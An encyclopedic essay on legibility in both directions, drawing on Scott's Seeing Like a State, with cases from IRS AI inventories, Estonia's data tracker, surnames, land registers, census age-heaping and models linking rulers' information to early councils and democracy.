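# Who can read whom: the legibility of society to institutions and of institutions to society

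## What legibility is and the two directions it can take

Legibility is how far an outsider can observe, record and act on what someone or something does. The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a history of how states made their populations readable. Scott applied it to how states see their people, but people also try to see what the state does, and they have a hard time holding a government accountable if they can't. Legibility therefore has two directions: the legibility of society is how well institutions can read the people they govern or serve, and the legibility of institutions is how well those people can read the institutions.

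The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reads wages very well, because employers send it the same figures that workers put on their returns, but it reads a self-employed plumber's income badly. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of income where third parties report substantially on it, and about 55 percent where they report little or nothing. IRS officials say that third-party reports let the agency check returns and give taxpayers less reason to misstate income they know it already has on record. Without such reports, the agency is close to guessing until it audits. Once audited, about 37 percent of taxpayers who had claimed losses or no income moved into a higher income bracket.

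Taxpayers can read the tax code, but they can learn much less about how the IRS chooses whom to audit, which software now helps decide. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The agency had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as research exempt from publication, so a taxpayer who read every public entry would learn of fewer than half. A supplement from GAO (2026) describes 57. The agency's internal list omitted several tools that officials said they had contracted to help build criminal cases, and a system for spotting insider threats, begun in November 2022, was added only in June 2025. Some of the secrecy toward the public is reasonable, since evaders who knew exactly how the IRS picks returns would file in ways that avoid selection, but that doesn't justify leaving tools off the agency's own internal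 list.

### The terms

The wage report works because every employer fills in the same form. Standardization means replacing varied local names, measures, tenures or records with uniform ones that an outsider can use. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes Scott's description of early modern states turning society into "a legible and administratively more convenient format". This convenience has no built-in purpose. Scott's starkest example is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, which guided the round-up of the city's Jews. Scott pointed out that the same map could in principle have been used to feed them.

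Opacity is the degree to which someone or something actually escapes being read, whatever the cause. Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (2026), define it for citizens facing a state and stress that different causes can produce the same level of opacity. Citizens of a country with weak privacy law and widespread encryption may be as opaque to the state as those of a country with strong law and little encryption. The idea also applies to institutions. An AI tool at a tax agency may be opaque because officials classified it, because nobody listed it, or because nobody can explain how it works. The effect on the taxpayer is the same in each case, but the remedies are quite different.

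An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. A plumber knows about his cash jobs, and the IRS knows how it selects returns to audit. Asymmetries do the most damage between a principal and the agent who acts on the principal's behalf. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) draws on an older argument from political science that agencies grow more expert than the elected politicians who instruct them, and that administrative procedures exist partly to narrow that gap. Voters are also principals, though they act through the politicians they elect.

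Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The relationship has three steps. The actor informs a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, about what it did. The forum questions the actor. Then the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a body other than the actor's principal, such as a court. Different bodies can also perform different steps. For example, GAO can extract information from the IRS and ask awkward questions, but audit offices usually cannot enforce anything and leave that to the legislature.

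Making institutions legible supplies only information. Bovens insists that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, since an agency can publish everything without any particular forum examining it. Lubin and Beny (2026), in *Legibility, answerability, and refusal*, express the demand for legibility as a question from someone an automated system has judged: "can I read what reads me?" They say that a person who can read the judgement but cannot answer back has "a window onto a verdict". Caputo calls the legibility of institutions "scrutability", presents it as roughly the inverse of Scott's "legibility", and treats it as a precondition of accountability. Caputo divides it into understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing who is responsible for it, though an agency can provide either without the other.

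Accountability originally meant that subjects accounted to their king. Bovens traces the word to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they possessed, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Only later were rulers expected to account to their subjects.

### Firms and platforms are institutions too

Under these definitions, an "institution" can be any organization that keeps records on many people and acts on them, whether it is a ministry, a bank or a social network. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that the power at issue is the power to classify, which has long existed in markets. Grain buyers, for example, drew up categories of grain that favoured themselves over the farmers they bought from. Machine learning sorts people in a similar way but more finely. Netflix, for instance, places its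 viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities".

Whether an institution is public or private still matters for remedies, because a rule that opens a ministry's files may not apply to a company's. It matters less for who sees what because, as Alston and Carugati note, commercial intermediaries now hold data about much of daily life, and the state can buy or subpoena it.

### Four combinations

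Legibility can be high or low in each direction, and there are real cases of all four combinations. An institution that sees more of society therefore doesn't necessarily let society see less of it.

| | Institution easy to read | Institution hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| **People easy to read** | Estonia's state registers, with their data tracker | Credit scoring in the United States |
| **People hard to read** | US sole traders and the IRS's tax gap research | The countryside under the emperor Justinian |

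Estonia holds its people's records in digital registers that many agencies can query. Its data tracker lets anyone log in to the state portal and see who looked at their records, when and why. Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, gives the standard example of a doctor who opens the file of a neighbour who is not a patient. The fine is typically up to €100. Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate thinks the log prevents violations before they happen, though this is an official's judgement rather than a measured effect. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, credits the tracker with exposing several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

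The Estonian state is only relatively easy to read. In November 2026 the tracker covered 22 databases, and participation was voluntary. The government has approved a bill, not yet passed by parliament, that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. People under surveillance would be notified only after the proceedings had ended. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, has found agencies looking at bank data without a proper legal basis. Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that state institutions made tens of thousands of inquiries to banks in a year.

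American credit scoring makes borrowers legible to lenders without making lenders' decisions legible to borrowers. Farrell and Fourcade describe how individual scores replaced redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black, after the law forbade lenders to discriminate by category. Redlining had been visible to anyone who looked at a map. The scores were abstract, and borrowers found them harder to contest or organize against, since people can argue with a category only if they know they are in it. Some lenders' models now use even weak signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

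Sole traders and the IRS also show how people can be hard for an institution to read while the institution is easy for them to read. In the audits for 2014 and 2015, about 65 percent of taxpayers with sole-trader income had underreported it, by some $13,500 on average. The IRS's attempts to measure such evasion, however, are public. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the agency cut its yearly research sample from 45,000 returns to about 4,000, that a statistical correction for what examiners miss raises estimated individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, and that officials do not know whether the correction is too big or too small. The public probably knows more about how the IRS estimates evasion than the IRS knows about any given sole trader. Yet the IRS also keeps half its AI uses off the public list, so these combinations describe a relationship on a particular subject, never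 an institution as a whole.

The remaining box, in which neither side can read the other, is the oldest. Cato Unbound's *perhaps sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott in an online magazine, describes Flavius Apion, a sixth-century landlord who also headed the emperor Justinian's bureaucracy. Apion's hired soldiers beat tenants who displeased him. Justinian worried about such private forces but could not see into the countryside well enough to stop them. The evidence is thinner than for the other boxes. The essay shows that tenants lacked protection, but one has to infer that they could find out little about an administration their own landlord ran. The case still counts against the idea that escaping the state's view makes people free, since the essay observes that one tenant, Anoup, does not sound liberated.

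Four hand-picked cases show that each combination is possible, but not how common each is or whether one tends to turn into another.

### Why the two are not mirror images

An institution can make people provide information in the format it chooses. States imposed surnames to tax individuals, and a taxpayer who declines to file a return today pays a penalty. Taxpayers can ask the IRS to publish its audit rules in a format they choose, but they cannot compel it to.

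Institutions sometimes take on a standard, readable form, but generally only when another institution makes them. The Estonian tracker depends on a technical protocol, set out in the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, which every participating register must follow so that all the logs look alike to the citizen. In 2026 the justice ministry gave the agencies that use the enforcement register, a gateway to bank data, until October 1 to connect. The tax board and the bailiffs did. Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that the police and the Internal Security Service did not finish the software in time, and that on October 22 the ministry asked for their access to be shut off. The ministry could require agencies to be readable themselves before they read people's data because it controlled access to the register, which no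 account holder did.

Legibility also depends on who writes the record. The IRS reads wages well because employers report them, not workers. Institutions mostly report on themselves, as a self-employed plumber does. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of public participation in government AI projects, similarly argues that an agency can account only for what it has recorded, so even with better records the agency still controls what outsiders can know. The paper says its argument would be refuted by a single case in which a well-designed participatory process gave a community real accountability over a working public AI system without outside legal authority. Estonia is not such a case, because a ministry used its legal powers to force compliance. GAO reports on the IRS much as an employer reports a worker's wages, and it noticed the missing criminal-case tools.

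A released record also helps only people who can use it. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. The material is public, but a person with a job could read hardly any of it. When Kirss asks audiences who has read the privacy policy of the last app they used, usually no one raises a hand. Explanations may not help lay readers either. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that disclosing an algorithm, or telling people what change in their circumstances would have altered its output, can leave citizens dependent on experts and officials.

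The people have one advantage over institutions. A tax agency has to read each taxpayer separately, whereas a single auditor or reporter who reads the agency well has read it for everybody. The legibility of institutions therefore requires a few capable readers with access, and a forum that will act on what they find, rather than millions of diligent citizens.

### The question about AI

AI may make society more legible to institutions and institutions less legible to society, though this still has to be tested. Alston and Carugati give reasons to expect both. They describe a ratchet in which each round of digital technology lets the state see more, while legal corrections arrive late and leave the data already gathered in place. They add that a state that relies on opaque automated systems compromises its own accountability. Estonia may be heading for a similar problem despite its tracker.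 *Mugavuse ja vabaduse vahetuskaup ehk Miks Eesti nähtamatu e-riik mind murelikuks teeb?* (2026) (roughly, "Trading freedom for convenience, or why Estonia's invisible e-state worries me"), an essay in the cultural weekly Sirp, discusses official plans to make dealings with the state "invisible" by 2030, with services running automatically in the background. People who never apply for anything may never notice that the state has made a decision they could question.

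Coyle (2022) observes that official statisticians have more data than ever but find it increasingly difficult to make the economy legible to the state, because their categories no longer fit digital services. This observation concerns whole economies rather than individuals, but it suggests that more data may not make society more legible to institutions. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* raises the possibility that AI makes the world legible to other software "but not to the person who actually is in charge". An institution could then act on descriptions of people that nobody inside it has read.

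Caputo argues that AI could make government both more capable and easier to scrutinize, because courts, legislators and the public could use it to examine collections of records too large for them to read now. US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo's argument is a proposal, and it depends on new duties to document and audit the systems. Legibility in each direction can change independently, so evidence that AI helps agencies read people does not show whether the public can still scrutinize those agencies.

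## How states made their populations readable

Premodern states knew very little about the people they ruled. First Things' *Legibility* quotes Scott's description of such a state as "partially blind", with no detailed map of its land and no common measure for comparing what it did know. Local elites had good reason to keep officials uninformed. Officials who couldn't tell what a district produced sometimes demanded so much that people fled or rebelled, and sometimes so little that the ruler ran short of money and soldiers.

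*Seeing Like a State* describes how officials made their populations readable. Local practices worked well for the people who used them but differed from village to village. Officials were strangers to all these villages and needed a single record in which they could compare them. They wrote down the few features that mattered to them, usually for tax, and ignored the rest. Then they used the law to make the practices fit the record. AI that reads free text may now make a uniform record less necessary.

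Scott's clearest example of the last step is forestry. His essay for Cato Unbound describes how eighteenth-century foresters in Prussia and Saxony estimated how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. They sorted trees into five sizes, estimated the timber in each, counted the trees in sample areas and calculated from growth rates how much they could cut. Their tables left out the fodder, thatch, fruit and medicines that villagers took from the same forest. The foresters then replanted the forest to suit the tables, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. This gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century. After that, the soil that the old forest had built up was depleted, and growth declined steeply.

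### Surnames

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. Neighbours told one John from another by his trade, his father or where he lived, and his children usually didn't inherit the extra name. These names worked within a village but were of little use to a tax collector working from a list. Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on a 2017 article by the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, reports that about 90 percent of men in premodern Britain shared six first names.

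In 1427 Florence tried to record the name, age, home, land and wealth of everyone it ruled. About a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames became rarer roughly as the government's presence weakened. The survey largely failed because people stalled, and some families in the poorest parts of Tuscany had no surname until the seventeenth century. Western states later made surnames compulsory almost everywhere.

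Once children inherited surnames, an official could find the same family on a tax roll, a conscription list and a property deed without relying on a neighbour who might lie. The official name left out most of the information in the old one, since a man called Miller no longer had to be the miller.

States imposed surnames for different purposes. In the United States, officials gave Native Americans English surnames along with property deeds, as part of an effort to seize most tribal land. In Canada, the Inuit got surnames when welfare and health agencies arrived. Some states never imposed them. Icelanders still take a name from their father's first name, and Indonesia and Malaysia moved straight to newer kinds of identification. Officials need only an identifier that is unique and doesn't change, and a number meets those requirements better than a surname.

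### Land

Customary rules about land could be complicated. *The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang, 2013) repeats some of Scott's examples. Every family might have the right to gather firewood in the village woods for its own use but not for sale. In a shortage, the village might send a woman back to her parents if she had married in and had no children. To apply such rules, villagers had to know who was related to whom and how many children each household had. A tax collector wanted to know what each plot yielded and who would pay the tax.

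A cadastral map marks the boundaries of every plot. Once officials linked it to a register that named an owner for each plot, they could send out tax bills without the village's help, and a buyer from elsewhere could find out whose land it was. But the register left out customary rights, such as the right to gather firewood. Scott argues that the map created a system of ownership as much as it described one, because the law enforced its categories. The person named in the register became the owner, and people with only customary rights to the same land could lose them.

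Better records also changed who governed. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), which studies colonial Mexico, argues that rulers who don't know what an area produces often leave local elites to run it, giving up revenue and control. When rulers know more, they can check on these elites, and replacing them with their own officials becomes more attractive. The new officials need checking too, which gives rulers a reason to pay for more censuses and tax offices. Some of the people who lost power because of legibility were therefore local elites, and villagers may not have regretted their removal.

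### Measures

In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.99 in Seine-en-Montagne and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil, according to Knowt. An official who added up reports from these places without converting the units could be wrong by a factor of more than three. The *aune*, a measure of length used for cloth, also had at least seventeen versions.

Scattered Thoughts, a reader's notes on Scott's book, explains that the French state wanted to know how much tax it could take before peasants starved and rebelled. It could not collect the figures without common units. Landlords and tenants had long fought over local measures, because whoever controlled the measure could change what the tenant owed. Several attempts to impose a national standard failed before the metric system slowly succeeded, helped by the growth of long-distance trade and the ideas of the French Revolution.

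Uniform measures let officials compare harvests and prices across the country, and let a tenant check a landlord's sums, but they left out information about how land was used. Scott notes that peasants often measured a field by the days it took to work or the seed it needed. Two one-hectare fields look identical in a register even if one has good soil and the other is a stony hillside.

Official measures can also change behaviour without any law requiring it. France taxed houses by their doors and windows, since an assessor could count these from the street and they were a good guide to a house's size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The state could make up the lost revenue by raising the rate per window, but Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

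### When simplification ends in disaster

Most simplification does not lead to catastrophe. *Seeing Like a State* argues that the worst state schemes of the twentieth century combined four things:

1. The state had simplified nature and society into categories it could administer.
2. Its planners held what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, a great confidence that they could redesign society on scientific lines.
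3. The state was authoritarian, and was willing and able to force its plans on people.
4. Civil society, meaning the organizations people form outside the state, was too weak to resist.

Soviet collectivization had all four. The planners admired the huge mechanized farms of the United States and forced peasants with very different land and skills into standardized farms. As Scattered Thoughts recounts, officials were under pressure from above to deny failures, so the plans soon stopped matching what was happening. Peasants grew most of their own food on small private plots in their spare time, and vast numbers starved. In the 1970s Tanzania moved peasants into planned villages, often far from the land they knew how to farm, and made them use methods that failed in the local climate. The authorities heard reports of atrocities but insisted they were isolated cases.

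Simplification and ideology explain why planners make bad plans. The other two conditions concern how well society can read the state, and they explain why nobody stops the planners. People who cannot find out what the state intends, publish what it has done or punish those responsible have little chance of correcting it. The planners also lose the critics who would have told them that the harvest figures were false, so an authoritarian state can have excellent registers of its peasants and still not know that they are starving.

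Scott derived the four conditions mainly from schemes that failed, so we cannot infer from them how often a state with all four avoids disaster. It is clearer that simplification alone is not enough to cause disaster, since vaccination programmes and food standards also impose a simple model on a complicated society and have done a great deal of good.

### Whether legible states are more capable

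If legibility is as useful to states as Scott believes, states with more legible populations should collect more tax. Lee and Zhang measure legibility using a common error in censuses. People who don't know their exact age tend to round it, so a poor census shows too many people aged 30 or 35 and too few aged 31. People have more reason to know their age when the state uses it to decide who may vote or must serve in the army, and a birth certificate makes it easier to remember. In the 1920s, Soviet law required proof of age for marriage in Central Asia, but many Muslim men there never used the Soviet registry and continued to marry before a mullah, so they had little use for an exact age.

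The 2017 article relies on the Myers index, which looks at the last digit of each reported age. If everyone reports correctly, about 10 percent of ages should end in each digit. The index, *M*, adds up how far the actual percentage for each digit, *p*, is from 10, and halves the total:

*M* = ½ × ( |*p*₀ − 10| + |*p*₁ − 10| + … + |*p*₉ − 10| )

Populations usually have more people aged 30 than 39, even when nobody rounds their age, so the calculation averages over ten overlapping age ranges to remove this effect. *M* is 0 when there is no rounding and 90 when every age ends in the same digit. It is roughly the minimum percentage of people who reported an age with the wrong last digit. Canada scored 0.18 in 1991, and Pakistan scored 45.67 in 1973. Lee and Zhang define legibility as 90 − *M*.

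The calculation covers 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. Knowt reports that in provinces of 12 countries, a one standard deviation increase in legibility was associated with an increase in income tax revenue of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. More legible countries also had better public services. For Kenya, the same increase in legibility corresponded to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and a literacy rate 11 percentage points higher.

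These are correlations, and Lee and Zhang do not claim that legibility caused the differences. A competent government will probably be better at both counting people and taxing them. The literacy figure is especially weak evidence, since many people learn the arithmetic they need to work out their age at school. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2019) avoids that problem by scoring 85 states, from 1789 onwards, on whether they had institutions such as regular censuses, population registers and a statistical agency. But a state can have a statistical agency and still produce bad statistics, and the census errors are a good way to detect this.

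The best evidence on how legibility raises tax revenue comes from Denmark. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer or bank had also reported, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The American figures show the same pattern. The following year, the Danish authority sent letters threatening randomly chosen taxpayers with an audit. Recipients declared more self-reported income, but the letters didn't change how much third-party-reported income they declared, because the authority already knew about it.

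Kleven and colleagues found that having self-reported income predicted evasion far better than traits such as sex, age and church membership did. People weren't assigned their jobs at random, so those with self-reported income might also be less honest than employees, but Danes seem to pay tax on their wages largely because they can't avoid it.

Denmark also has a tax authority that acts on the information it holds. In *Becoming Legible to the State*, Okunogbe (2025) tested a tax intervention that paid for itself within a year and still had an effect in the fourth. The study concluded that taxation needs both legibility and enforcement, since a state can know who owns a house and still be unable to make the owner pay. Political stability may matter too. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land survey that Napoleon began in France, argues that in unstable conditions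 the revenue benefits of such a survey may stay local. So legibility makes a state more capable when the state already has the officials and authority to use it.

### What registration gives people

Being on record exposes people to taxation and conscription, but it can also help them. Scott gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. Someone bleeding after a car crash there is much better off giving the ambulance service the state's name for the road, Route 77.

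Registered people can also claim things from the state. In 1966 Tanzania made birth registration compulsory in its major towns. People who registered because of the reform became more likely to get higher education and government jobs, but also more likely to pay tax directly. Registration did not affect whether they attended primary school, for which officials did not require a certificate. Those who registered came disproportionately from elite families, and fewer people registered in places that collected more tax. Tanzanians were aware of the trade-off. Before the 1965 election, the vice president had to promise publicly that registering to vote would not lead to a tax bill, and many people apparently didn't believe him.

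Tanzania's experience supports part of Scott's account, since registration did expose people to tax. But it also shows that being illegible to the state has disadvantages, which poorer people are more likely to face. Even now, fewer than a fifth of Tanzanians have a birth certificate.

Several critics in the Cato Unbound exchange thought Scott gave such benefits too little weight. The economist Donald Boudreaux pointed out that American lenders use Social Security numbers to identify borrowers, which lets people get credit from strangers. He also asked why freedom and capitalism had not flourished before the modern state, when rulers could see so little. J. Bradford DeLong argued that a state that cannot see society cannot protect people from bandits or local strongmen, though he accepted that a state that can see society may still terrorize it. The political theorist Jacob Levy reminded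 libertarians that John Locke's ideal state, which would protect private property, would need excellent maps to settle land disputes.

Scott agreed with much of this. *Seeing Like a State* had already described the creation of a standardized French citizen, with the same rights as every other, as a great emancipation that also made mass conscription possible. In the exchange, Scott denied defending local practices in general, since many are oppressive. He said legibility is a capacity, and whether it is good or bad "depends on the purpose for which it is used."

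### Markets make people legible too

The other main criticism was that states are not the only bodies that standardize. The political scientist Henry Farrell argued that global markets depend on standard grades of goods, and that these destroy local knowledge much as a state's categories do. Scott had already written in his opening essay that large-scale capitalism standardizes at least as ruthlessly as the state, though a company's simplifications must make a profit. Levy thought Scott recognized this but had said little about when markets standardize on their own and when states push them to. Peasants, for example, have often had to sell crops because a tax collector demanded cash. Levy also saw a large moral difference between pressuring people to sell their land by offering a high price and driving them off it with an army, as happened to American Indians.

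Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology policy, drew a similar distinction, with the internet as his example. Internet addresses are highly standardized, but people adopted them because they were useful, and in 2010 users could still choose not to identify themselves. Lee argued that voluntary standards tend to be less useful for coercive purposes such as collecting taxes, because people adopt them only as far as they benefit from them.

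In reply, Scott accepted that markets standardize and that coercion matters, but treated coercion as a question of degree. At one extreme, the Dutch in Java decided that a loosely connected group of people were "Chinese" and gave them their own zone, courts and headmen. After about sixty years, people in this largely invented category had come to think of themselves as Chinese. At the other extreme is language, which academies try to regulate but speakers change as they like. Markets can fall anywhere between the two. Scott argued that rich companies use lobbying and the law to turn competitive markets into protected ones, and that a poor person's agreement to their terms may be voluntary only in a narrow sense.

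Whether people could refuse a state's scheme explains the harm it did better than the state's purpose does. Tanzania's government moved peasants into new villages to modernize their farming. Its intentions were good, but the peasants had no choice about moving, and the result was a disaster. The same government also wanted people to register births, but those who thought a certificate was not worth the tax could mostly stay off the register.

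## Why a ruler who sees clearly has less need to ask

A government that wants a share of what people produce has to know roughly how much they produce. If it can't find out for itself, it depends on the producers to tell it, and they can ask for something in return. Several political economists have theorized that rulers must therefore bargain with their subjects unless they can observe production themselves. If they are right, people lose some of their power to make rulers explain themselves as their society becomes easier to read.

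### A farmer, a harvest and a signal

*Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017) models a ruler who controls land and a tenant who farms it. Growing conditions are good with probability *p*, and the harvest is good only if conditions are good and the tenant works hard. The ruler sees the harvest but not the effort or the conditions, so after a poor harvest the ruler can't be sure whether the tenant was lazy or unlucky. The ruler also gets a signal about conditions, such as the height of a river's flood, which is right with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.5 the signal is worthless, and at *q* = 1 it is always right.

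The ruler can pay the farmer a bonus for a good harvest. The ruler can also threaten to evict the farmer if the harvest is poor when the signal says conditions were good. Eviction is costly for the ruler too, who has to find and train a replacement. A hard-working farmer loses the land only if conditions really were bad and the signal wrongly says they were good:

chance of wrongful eviction = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

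Suppose conditions are good in four years out of five, so *p* = 0.8. The ruler would evict 10 percent of hard-working farmers each year at *q* = 0.5, but only 2 percent at *q* = 0.9. With the better signal, the ruler would also catch about 74 percent of lazy farmers each year instead of 50 percent.

To illustrate the model, Mayshar and colleagues assume that a bad harvest is a little over half the size of a good one and that evicting a farmer loses the ruler two average harvests. The table applies their formulas to these numbers, with amounts in average harvests per year. The last column shows what the farmer has left after the costs of living and working.

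| Accuracy (*q*) | Hard-working farmers evicted under the threat | Cost of these evictions to the ruler | Ruler's saving on bonuses | Does the ruler use the threat? | Farmer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.05 | No | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.08 | 0.06 | No | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.07 | Yes | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 0.07 | Yes | 0.03 |

The threat saves money because a farmer who is afraid of losing the land will work for a smaller bonus. When the signal is poor, though, the ruler would lose more by evicting good farmers than the threat saves, so the ruler does better by never evicting anyone. The farmer then has secure tenure and in effect owns the land. The ruler gives up the power to evict only because it would be too expensive to use. This differs from the economist Douglass North's argument that rulers grant property rights to encourage investment, since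 nobody invests in this model.

With these numbers, the ruler starts using the threat when accuracy reaches about 0.84. At that point the farmer loses about two thirds of the surplus, while the ruler is no better off and gains only as the signal improves further. A small improvement in the ruler's signal may therefore be very bad for the farmer. Even with a perfect signal, when the ruler never evicts a hard-working farmer by mistake, the farmer still keeps less than a third of what an unobserved farmer would keep. Mayshar and colleagues conclude that "privacy" may protect people's freedom and possibly their income.

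They extend the model to a king and the governors who collect the king's taxes. The result resembles the earlier argument about local elites in colonial Mexico. If the king can't tell whether a district has had a good year, its governor stays in office and keeps any revenue above what a bad year would bring in. If the king can tell, the governor hands over more and risks dismissal.

### Egypt and Mesopotamia

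Mayshar and colleagues apply the model to three regions of the ancient Near East. In Egypt, farming depended on the Nile's annual flood, which varied a lot from year to year. But in any one year farmers along the river faced similar conditions, so an official who knew the water level had a good idea of the harvest. Egyptians were recording the level by the third millennium BCE. In the Middle Ages the government used it to predict revenue, and Mayshar and colleagues conjecture that the pharaohs did the same. As the model predicts, Egyptian peasants generally didn't own their land, the few private leases that survive from antiquity ran for a single year, and the early pharaohs could remove their governors.

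In southern Mesopotamia, farmers relied on canals, and the local elite who managed the water knew what each field was likely to yield, but a distant king did not. Tenants worked the land for urban elites, and the cities resisted central rule for most of two millennia. Sargon of Akkad united them in about 2350 BCE, but his state lasted less than two centuries, and the next lasted only a century. Kings of individual cities usually governed alongside councils and assemblies. In northern Mesopotamia, farmers relied on rain, and both rainfall and terrain were uneven, so even local rulers found harvests hard to judge. Many families there owned the land they farmed, and early towns controlled only the area within about 5 kilometres.

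The three cases fit the model well, but they are a weak test because Mayshar and colleagues already knew how each had turned out. Much of the evidence on Egyptian tenure also comes from medieval and later periods. Other scholars explain Egypt's strong state by the deserts around the Nile, which made it hard for peasants to leave. Mayshar and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the north and south of Mesopotamia differed. Their account of the south relies on the elite's control of the canals, but an elite with that control can cut off a farmer's water as well as estimate the harvest. Treating this control as a form of transparency makes it difficult to separate the effect of information from the effect of force.

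A modern case they cite separates the two somewhat better. When the price of coltan, a bulky ore, rose in the Democratic Republic of Congo, rival armed groups in the coltan regions stopped fighting, and a single group came to monopolize violence in each place. Gold is easy for miners to hide, and a rise in its price had no such effect. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, 2021) argues similarly that states grew out of a reliance on cereals, which an elite can easily tax, rather than out of higher food production as such.

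### Councils as a source of information

Farmers in this model keep more if the ruler can't see what they produce, but nobody asks for their consent. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue in *Origins of Early Democracy* that rulers who struggled to learn what people produced gave them a role in government to find out.

Suppose a village harvests either 100 or 140 sacks of grain, and the villagers will flee if the ruler leaves them with fewer than 80. A ruler who doesn't know which kind of year it is can demand 20 sacks and miss out on 40 more in good years, or demand 60 and drive the villagers away in the first bad year. A council of villagers could tell the ruler how much they can pay. They have a reason to lie, but Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, thinks they could be honest enough if they also wanted what the tax paid for, such as defence, and preferred to avoid a fight.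 The council doesn't need a formal veto to have influence, because the ruler depends on what its members know.

Stasavage calls this kind of government "early democracy". In it, a ruler governs jointly with a council or assembly whose members are independent of the ruler. The Huron of North America, for example, had village and central councils with broad participation, including by women. Stasavage argues that such systems were most likely where societies were small, where rulers were unsure what people produced, and where people could leave or the ruler needed them to fight. In the Democracy Paradox interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he describes consent in these societies as an everyday matter in which people at least had to nod their heads.

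Ahmed and Stasavage tested the argument on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, an anthropological database of societies from around the world. They had no direct measure of what each ruler knew, so they used the variation in potential calorie yields across nine neighbouring squares of land, each about 10 kilometres wide, reasoning that officials find land harder to assess when its yields vary more. The yields are calculated without irrigation, so the measure should not reflect anything a state had built.

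The *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* gives results for 158 societies, 60 percent of which had a local or central council. After controls for region and geography, the coefficient on variability is 0.064, with a standard error of 0.022. Variability is on a roughly logarithmic scale, so a society with twice as much of it was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a council. The effect is modest, and the whole model explains only about a tenth of the variation in councils. Controlling for each society's main crop cuts the sample to 128 and lowers the estimate to 0.052, which is no longer statistically significant.

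Ahmed and Stasavage found no clear link between land variability and trade. Such a link could have offered another explanation for councils, since people might set them up to manage trade. They also looked at the crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1500, which changed what land could yield for reasons unrelated to local politics. Societies where the new crops increased variability more were more likely to have councils.

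The estimated effect varies widely by region. It is about 0.2 or more in Mesoamerica and the Andes and in eastern parts of the Americas, but slightly below zero in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage say such differences are unsurprising because variability should matter only where people can credibly threaten to revolt or leave. However, Stasavage's book cites scholars who think people in precolonial Africa could easily leave because population density was low, so the theory ought to work well there.

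### Officials instead of councils

A ruler can also send officials to measure production. By the end of the fourteenth century, Chinese officials set tax rates using maps that recorded the soil of individual plots. Stasavage argues that a ruler with such maps had less need to consult local people. England's Domesday survey, made three centuries earlier, contains almost nothing about soil quality.

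European rulers were much weaker as a result. Song China in 1086 and the Abbasid caliphate in 850 each collected more than ten times the share of their economy in central taxes that England or France did around 1300. Philip IV of France, whom historians often credit with centralizing the royal administration, had a few dozen permanent central officials and had to negotiate with one local group after another to raise money.

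The Middle East comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Rulers in Arabia before Islam governed through councils, since they had no bureaucracy and nomads who disliked a decision could move away. Then Arab armies conquered Iraq, where the Sasanian empire had recently built a bureaucracy to tax its rich farmland. The conquerors kept the officials, and the caliphs became hereditary rulers with little need to consult anyone. Stasavage attributes this to the inherited state rather than to Islam, noting that the Koran itself tells rulers to consult. But the conquests also created an empire thousands of miles across, and face-to-face councils would have been hard to maintain even without an inherited bureaucracy.

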